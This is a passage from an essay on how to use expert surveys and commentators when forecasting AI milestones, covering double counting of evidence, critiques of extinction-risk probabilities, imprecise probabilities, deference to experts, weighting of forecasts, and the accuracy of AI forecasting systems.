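The easiest mistake when updating is to count evidence the respondents already had. The 2023 ESPAI ran from 5 to 24 October. By then, as Grace and colleagues note, researchers had seen the launch of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Claude. A reader who starts from the 2023 survey and then raises the estimate because GPT-4 was impressive has counted GPT-4 twice. Raising it for GPT-4 would be reasonable if the reader had started from the 2022 edition, which closed before any of those systems came out.

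Progress that respondents expected shouldn't move the estimate much either, even if it comes after the survey. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by itself. If AI does these things roughly on time, that is progress they already expected when they put HLMI in 2047. A useful test for any news is whether the respondents would have answered differently had they known about it.

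Double counting can also happen between steps. The forecasts for mathematics were so late that a reader could use them to justify either shortening all the waiting times or treating the Riemann proof as strong evidence, but not both, because the proof is part of what made them late. In the example, the cut of a quarter relies on the record for benchmarks and programming, so the proof can still count as new evidence. A reader who raised the cut to half because of mathematics, and then multiplied by 1.5 for the proof as well, would get 73% instead of 64%, and the extra nine points would come from counting the same surprise twice.

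Several pieces of news may also have one cause. AI produced a run of mathematical results in the autumn of 2026. Once we know that AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, further proofs are likely whether HLMI is near or far, so the ratio for each of them should be close to 1. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of three results would overstate the evidence, raising the middle case from 54% to 80%.

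Choosing which news to count has a similar effect. A reader who would have updated on a proof of any famous conjecture should ask how likely it was that AI would prove at least one of them. In both kinds of world, that chance is higher than the chance of proving one particular conjecture, and the ratio of the chances in the two worlds is probably smaller. The reader should also count disappointments, such as a household robot that missed its launch date, or all the updates will go the same way.

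### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Some critics think this method makes guesswork look more precise than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most developed version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction risk.

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Nothing similar has happened before AI-caused extinction. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution don't tell us whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
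- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
- **Judgement.** A forecaster can ask people to trust a number without an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers", and point out that a high estimate from the XPT's AI experts and a low one from its superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100.

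A good track record can't justify the third way for rare events, though it normally would. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so gives an event with a one-in-a-million chance a forecast 10,000 times too high. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores that the first forecaster is better. This is correct, and it's a strong reason not to treat anyone's success at forecasting benchmarks as support for their extinction estimate.

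They also argue that a government that limits what people may do, for example by restricting the release of AI models, owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that "a survey gave 5%" isn't such an explanation. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present researchers' combined numbers.

In a reply published by AI Impacts, Grace argues that governments can't avoid guessing about the future. Deciding to rush a technology or regulate it carefully means guessing how large its benefits and harms will be, even if no one writes down the odds. Reliable models would be better, but without them, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

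Suppose a college can spend $1 million now on redesigning its courses, which would save it $10 million if HLMI arrives by 2047 and nothing otherwise. The spending pays off on average if the chance of HLMI by then is above 10%. If the college's managers keep the money because they think such probabilities are meaningless, they are acting as if they had estimated the chance at less than 10%.

Grace concedes, however, that the survey's numbers are rough estimates, with little reason to think them highly reliable, and that it is often better to respond with urgent and more careful analysis than to act on the exact figures. Grace also uses the numbers for a more limited purpose, to show that people were wrong when they used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That conclusion depends only on many researchers having given extinction more than a tiny probability, so it would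 hold even if all their numbers were badly wrong.

Grace is right that a guess is unavoidable, but this doesn't show that the survey's guess is better than a minister's. The claim that such guesses are "often better" depends on track records, and there are none for predictions of extinction. The need to guess also doesn't answer the political argument, since citizens can reasonably ask for more than a survey's median before they accept costly restrictions.

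Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar difficulty with their own conclusion. They say governments should reject policies that restrict AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader's comment under the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. They answer in a footnote that those who want to limit people's freedom have to make the case. That political principle is defensible, but it is about who must produce evidence and doesn't make the risk any smaller. People who never agreed to the development of powerful AI could also say that it is being imposed on them.

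The argument is much weaker against the worked example than against extinction estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts as a guide, and they think AI milestones can be forecast in a way that can be useful to governments too. Milestones arrive often enough for people to build a record, and that record justified cutting the waiting times.

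They do warn about vague outcomes. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus had together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by contrast, is demanding enough to matter, but judges would find it hard to say when machines could do "every task". A planner can therefore use a probability of HLMI by 2047 as a rough number, but the 5% for extinction or a similar outcome is better treated as a sign that many researchers are worried.

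### A range instead of a number

Someone who finds 64% too precise can use a range that includes every probability the evidence doesn't rule out. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. In the worked example, the lowest reasonable figure is perhaps 16%, the uncorrected result from the question about occupations, and the highest is 85%.

The managers can still make a decision with a range that wide. The college's break-even point was 10%, and the whole range, from 16% to 85%, is above it, so they should spend the money and needn't argue about which number is right. If the redesign cost $4 million, the break-even point would be 40%, which is inside the range, and they would have to do more work on the estimate or make a judgment call.

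Someone has to choose the ends of a range, and those choices are as open to dispute as a single number would be. Evidence can also be slow to narrow a range. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a range from 20% to 60% becomes 27% to 69%, which is higher but slightly wider. A range from 0% to 100%, which represents complete open-mindedness, never changes, because no evidence can shift either end.

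People who use a range of probabilities also need a rule for decisions where different numbers in the range favor different choices. A common rule is to plan for the worst number, but then the decision depends on the least plausible estimate that anyone was willing to include. Using the middle of the range amounts to using a single number again. Delaying the decision is often sensible if the delay would do little harm. Otherwise, the decision-maker has to pick a number.

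It helps to say what a range covers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, individual experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, so a range that shows only how much the experts' best guesses differ leaves out a lot of the uncertainty.

For very small risks, even the choice of a central number can mislead. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's essay for a forecasting contest, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The mean is about 5%, which matches neither possibility, and half the time the true risk is 50 times smaller. This is a good reason to publish the whole range, but the mean is still worth keeping because the expected loss depends on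 it. An insurer who covered many such risks and charged for the typical one would not collect enough in premiums to pay its claims.

### Decisions that don't need a number

Some actions make sense at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible. The same commenter adds that such policies should also do good if the risk is high, which is a harder test. A law that requires AI companies to report serious accidents might pass both tests, since it would burden companies little if the accidents proved minor and would give early warning if they didn't.

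Other actions can wait for a visible sign. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments adjust their workforce policies when they see jobs disappearing or productivity changing, and keep investing in innovation whatever the date of AGI. They also propose triggers for rethinking plans that assume slow progress, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or doing more than half of AI research. Planners can then agree on what they would do if a sign appeared without having to agree on a date.

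Sometimes a probability is the wrong thing to ask for. As Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a government judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. Another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses asteroids as an example. The chance that one will wipe us out may be low partly because we would try to deflect it, so it would be a mistake to cite the low chance as a reason not to try. To judge a policy, a government needs two forecasts, one with the policy and one without, and ESPAI's questions about dates don't provide them.

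Waiting for signs of what AI will do works only if there is time to act on them. A college that can change its courses in a year can wait, but if the change takes ten years, its managers have to decide before the signs appear, so they need the probability.

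## When a commentator deserves more weight than the survey

Suppose the college's managers have worked out a probability from a survey and then read a newsletter with a good argument for a much higher one. They will probably want to move their estimate towards the newsletter's, because the newsletter contains reasons and the survey contains only numbers. Four conditions can justify doing so, and each can be tested.

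| What the commentator offers | Test |
|---|---|
| An argument the reader can check | Can the reader follow every step, and say why experts who know the argument still disagree? |
| A good scored record | Does it cover many similar questions, and has it held up since the reader first noticed it? |
| Newer information | Did it appear after the respondents answered, and would it have changed their answers? |
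| Freedom from a bias that experts share | Is the commentator really less biased, and at least as well informed? |

### The case for deferring

Philosophers disagree about how far other people's opinions should change one's own. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", which is that people should give the judgement of someone they consider equally reliable the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races disagree about which horse won a close finish. If each felt 70% sure of being right whenever they disagreed, then after enough races both would be almost certain of being the better judge, without ever finding out who won. Elga thinks this is absurd, and that seems right.

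Elga also says that if 99 equally reliable people have independently reached a different answer, their opinions should far outweigh one's own.

A commentator can deserve more weight when the survey's answer is an obvious blunder. The philosopher David Christensen, who is sympathetic to splitting the difference when people disagree, gives an example in which two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably favour $28, since both would have agreed beforehand that an absurd answer was probably wrong. Surveys can contain similar blunders. In 2022, researchers gave a future date for a poker milestone that AI had already reached.

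*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) goes further than Elga. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, because someone who has read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial. Lewis argues that readers can still work out what they think "by their own lights", but should act on the experts' consensus. The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, argues for unorthodox policies in public but thinks an economist with dictatorial power should carry out the consensus policy.

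This advice works well when experts agree and have a reliable way of finding the answer. Forecasts of HLMI meet neither condition. Lewis says that when experts disagree, we should have little confidence in any answer, so a modest reader should treat ESPAI's 2047 forecast for HLMI as very uncertain.

Strong modesty also has a problem when applied to itself. Lewis admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject it, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis exempts beliefs about modesty, which looks like special pleading. Still, deferring to experts can be a good habit even if the theory behind it has a flaw.

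A bigger practical difficulty is deciding who counts as equally reliable. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these, so she doesn't consider Beth an equal on abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's position. A reader who is convinced that AGI is close could likewise dismiss researchers because anyone who expects it in 2060 must be out of touch. Elga accepts that in practice people will defer most to those who already agree with them on related matters. But AI forecasters also disagree about questions that will be settled within a year, and both sides can use the results to judge reliability without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

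### Arguments the reader can check

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people study evidence that supports a probability of 20%, and one correctly says 20% while the other says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, though only one made a mistake. If the evidence supports 30% and two people misread it as 70% and 90%, both should move to 80%, and the view counts their new belief as reasonable. Kelly thinks this makes reasonable belief too easy to achieve.

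Kelly's objection is of limited use to most readers of AI surveys. Kelly agrees that someone who knows only the two opinions can do no better than split the difference, and most of these readers are close to that position. They could look up the research, but they couldn't judge what it implies about the next 20 years.

Even people who judge the evidence correctly should give some weight to others' opinions. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues one at a time, and each says it is wrong. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is valid. Someone with an invalid proof would feel just as sure at the start, and the colleagues' reactions are one way to tell the two cases apart.

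Eliezer Yudkowsky explains when an argument can replace an expert's opinion. In Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), expert opinion is useful because true claims tend to have good evidence behind them, and experts change their minds when they see it. The expert's belief is therefore a sign that evidence exists. Someone who has seen all the evidence no longer needs the sign:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument, expert's belief}) = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument})$$

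Yudkowsky compares this to judging whether a pavement is slippery. If a sprinkler runs only at night, learning that it is night makes a slippery pavement more likely. But once we know the sprinkler is on, knowing the time of day doesn't change that likelihood any further.

A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come close to this ideal, since anyone could run the checking programs without trusting the mathematician who announced it. Forecasts about AI hardly ever come that close. Yudkowsky's argument assumes a reader who can follow every technical step, and he accepts that experts are more likely to know about contrary evidence. A commenter under the post adds that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people publish are often only a small part of what convinced them. Another points out that popular cranks tend to explain themselves better than experts, and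 that the cranks' audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical details.

Readers can also miss a gap in an argument because nobody has pointed it out yet. In the early 2000s, some writers predicted a "fast take-off", in which AI would quickly go from modest to overwhelming abilities. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that great confidence in this prediction was unreasonable at the time, because its supporters had not addressed many possible counterarguments. A careful reader in 2005 could have followed every step of the original case and found nothing wrong, but some readers changed their minds years later when other people published some of those counterarguments.

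The arguments that pass the test are usually narrow. Bouchard criticized LEAP on the grounds that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The criticism required no knowledge of AI, and anyone who understood it was right to trust Bouchard over the Forecasting Research Institute, which then changed its report.

A commentator's broad argument deserves much less weight when experts already know it. Lewis describes a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must cost jobs. Professional economists know that argument and are still divided, so they presumably know something the student doesn't. Similarly, AI researchers have all heard that companies may run out of training data. A commentator who presents this as decisive needs to explain why so many researchers aren't convinced.

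### Biases that experts share

Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* makes a different case for independence by arguing that bad incentives can stop whole institutions from acting on what they could easily know. In its central example, Yudkowsky read economics blogs, concluded that the Bank of Japan was making a mistake costing trillions of dollars, and took the growth after a change of leadership as confirmation. Outsiders can be right in this way, but this is a single case, told because it seemed to work out, and economies grow or shrink for many reasons.

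Lewis answers such arguments with the question "How are you better?" Showing that experts have a poor record doesn't help a commentator who has no record. A bias that affects experts may affect amateurs just as much. Even if it affects only the experts, their greater knowledge may still make them more accurate. And if it discredits them completely, the right response may be to consult a different group of experts.

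Researchers tend to predict progress on computer tasks too late, and a commentator who has always expected fast progress may not share that bias. But readers can correct the survey's forecasts for it, so the bias is a reason to give the commentator more weight only if the corrected forecasts are still far off.

Sometimes a survey asks the wrong experts. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were on the way. The question seemed to be one for specialists in explosives, who would probably have said no. But the answer depended on nuclear physics, and physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes.

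The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their field. AI researchers may be trespassing when they forecast unemployment, which depends on wages, regulation and how quickly companies reorganise. A labour economist with a newsletter may be the better expert on that question, but would be trespassing by predicting when a robot will fold laundry.

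### News the respondents didn't have

Elga describes how to use an adviser who lacks some information. A weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't accept the 5% or ignore the forecaster. You should ask what the forecaster would say after learning about the clouds. If $P'$ stands for the adviser's probabilities and $X$ for your extra information, your own probability should be

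$$P(H \mid \text{adviser has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

For a survey, $X$ is the important news since the respondents answered, which they may have done long before publication. A commentator writing in October 2026, just after the fourth ESPAI came out, knew about nearly two years of results that its respondents didn't, though that doesn't make the commentator a better judge of those results. Readers who can estimate how the respondents would have reacted should update the survey themselves, as in the worked example of the Riemann proof. Other readers should turn to the commentator.

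Commentators often overestimate how much their new evidence should matter. Lewis suggests that people who think they have powerful new evidence should publish it and see whether experts change their minds. If the experts barely change their views, the evidence is probably weaker than it looked. Lewis also describes a bet in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert is persuaded; otherwise the contrarian pays.

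LEAP's repeated surveys offer an easier version of this test. A reader can check whether a result that a commentator called decisive changed the panel's answers the next time LEAP asked a similar question. Lewis accepts the delay as a downside of modesty, but a manager who has to decide this week can't wait for the next survey.

### Good records and lucky ones

If 1,000 commentators answer five yes/no questions by tossing a coin, the expected number who get all five right is

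$$1{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 31$$

Readers are much more likely to hear from those 31 than from the other 969, because people with perfect records mention them.

Some commentators do have skill, so suppose that ten of the 1,000 answer correctly 90% of the time and the rest guess. About six of the skilled ones and 31 of the guessers would get all five questions right. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that a commentator is skilled from 1% to 16%, and their next answer has only about a 56% chance of being right. With ten questions, three or four skilled commentators and about one guesser would get them all right, so a perfect record would raise the chance of skill to 78%.

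The best protection against mistaking luck for skill is to choose a commentator first and count only the predictions they make afterward. Of the 31 lucky guessers, only about one would also get the next five questions right.

This calculation assumes the questions are independent. If all five are about AI benchmarks and half of the 1,000 commentators always expect fast progress, 500 will have perfect records after a fast year. A useful record must include some questions that an enthusiast would have gotten wrong, such as ones about household robots or the effect of AI on GDP.

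Lewis thinks that people with a reputation as "correct contrarians" resemble venture capitalists, in that their bold guesses come true more often than chance would predict but still mostly fail. This is an impression, not a finding from scored predictions, and Lewis adds that some successful contrarians may have been lucky. If Lewis is right, a good contrarian's disagreement should make a reader less sure of the experts, but not convince the reader that the contrarian is more likely to be right.

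### Giving the commentator a weight

A reader who doesn't want to choose between the two can combine them. Suppose a survey gives an AI milestone a 10% chance by 2030 and a commentator gives it 60%. With a weight of 0.8 on the survey and 0.2 on the commentator, the weighted mean is

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 20\%$$

To average log-odds instead, we raise each forecast's odds to the power of its weight and multiply. The odds are 1/9 for the survey and 3/2 for the commentator:

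$$\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{0.8} \times \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{0.2} \approx 0.187$$

Odds of 0.187 are a probability of about 16%. There isn't one correct method for combining probabilities. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, found that even equal weight is hard to turn into a rule for probabilities, and that several obvious candidates don't work. Here the choice of method changes the answer by only four percentage points, while the choice of weight can change it by much more.

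| Weight on the commentator | Weighted mean | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 47% |

A scored record can justify a larger weight. The reader needs past questions on which the survey said about 10% and the commentator said about 60%, and can then count how often the event happened. For the weighted mean, the best weight on the commentator is

$$w = \frac{\text{share of events that happened} - 10\%}{60\% - 10\%}$$

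If 20% of the events happened, the weight should be 0.2. If seven out of 20 happened, or 35%, it should be 0.5.

Seven out of 20 is strong evidence against the survey's figure. If the events were independent and each had a 10% chance, seven or more would happen only about one time in 400. But among 1,000 commentators who had each disagreed with surveys on 20 such questions, two or three would have a record that good by luck. Even if the reader chose the commentator in advance, 20 questions only narrow the best weight to roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Hardly any commentator on AI has a record like this, and a weight of 0.2 is probably too much for one with no record.

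The other conditions call for a response other than giving the commentator more weight. If the commentator has newer information, the reader should first update the survey. Suppose the respondents would have said 25% had they known the news. Combining that with the commentator's 60% at the original weights gives 32% by averaging the probabilities and 31% by averaging the log-odds. If the commentator has found a clear error, as Bouchard did, the reader should correct it, because averaging the error with the criticism of it would make no sense.

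Commentators are also more useful to a reader when they give the number they reached on their own, before taking the survey into account. Lewis gives an example in which Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely. Their average is 53%. But if Beatrice moves to 60% out of respect for Adam and reports that figure, the average becomes 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times.

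### AI forecasting systems

Readers can now also ask an AI forecasting system. This is usually a general-purpose model inside a program that makes it search for evidence, split the question into parts and combine several estimates. In Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), one forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Superforecasters were still ahead in the October 2025 results, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best system,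 from the company Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Values that high mean that the test found no clear difference, but they don't show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

The comparison also uses an old baseline, the superforecasters' predictions from 2024, and the institute has to adjust for differences between the questions. Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and that they updated their predictions little. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the complaint is reasonable.

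Its second complaint is that the systems may be copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) looked for forecasters that had improved on those prices and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none among the 527 that ForecastBench had tested by August. Without this correction, about 26 of the 527 would seem to beat the market at the usual 5% threshold even if all of them were only as good as the market.

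Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system. A team of all 274 systems lost by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters made the average worse.

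The best AI systems are about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on short-range questions. Much less is known about their accuracy on long-range questions about AI, mainly because those questions don't have outcomes yet. Researchers can test a system on past events instead, but *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting such tests because information about the outcomes can leak into them.

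Alexander asked two systems how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The agreement shows that the systems reason much as a good forecaster does, but all three could still be wrong, and they may have relied on the same evidence.

AI systems may be especially bad at forecasting AI progress. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. AI seems to have solved one in September. This is only one case, but the forecasters underestimated AI progress, as most of the human errors did, so consulting an AI system may not correct the researchers' bias.

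The systems have also done worse on conditional questions, such as how employment would change if a government restricted AI. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they were significantly less accurate on these questions, and it is now running new tests. Some use the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can replay a position with one thing changed and see what difference it makes.

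For a question about the next few months, an AI system with a good tournament record deserves about as much weight as a skilled human forecaster. But it has no record on questions like HLMI by 2047, so its forecast there is just one more opinion. That forecast is also unlikely to be independent of ESPAI, because a system that searches the web will probably find the survey's results and may base its answer on them.

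On long-range questions, AI forecasting systems may be more useful for research than for the probabilities they give. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a system can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. A reader could have one collect a commentator's dated predictions or find researchers' replies to the commentator's main argument. De Neufville warns that the systems sometimes misapply probability and can be too confident in their reasoning, so the reader should check the sources for anything that would change the forecast.
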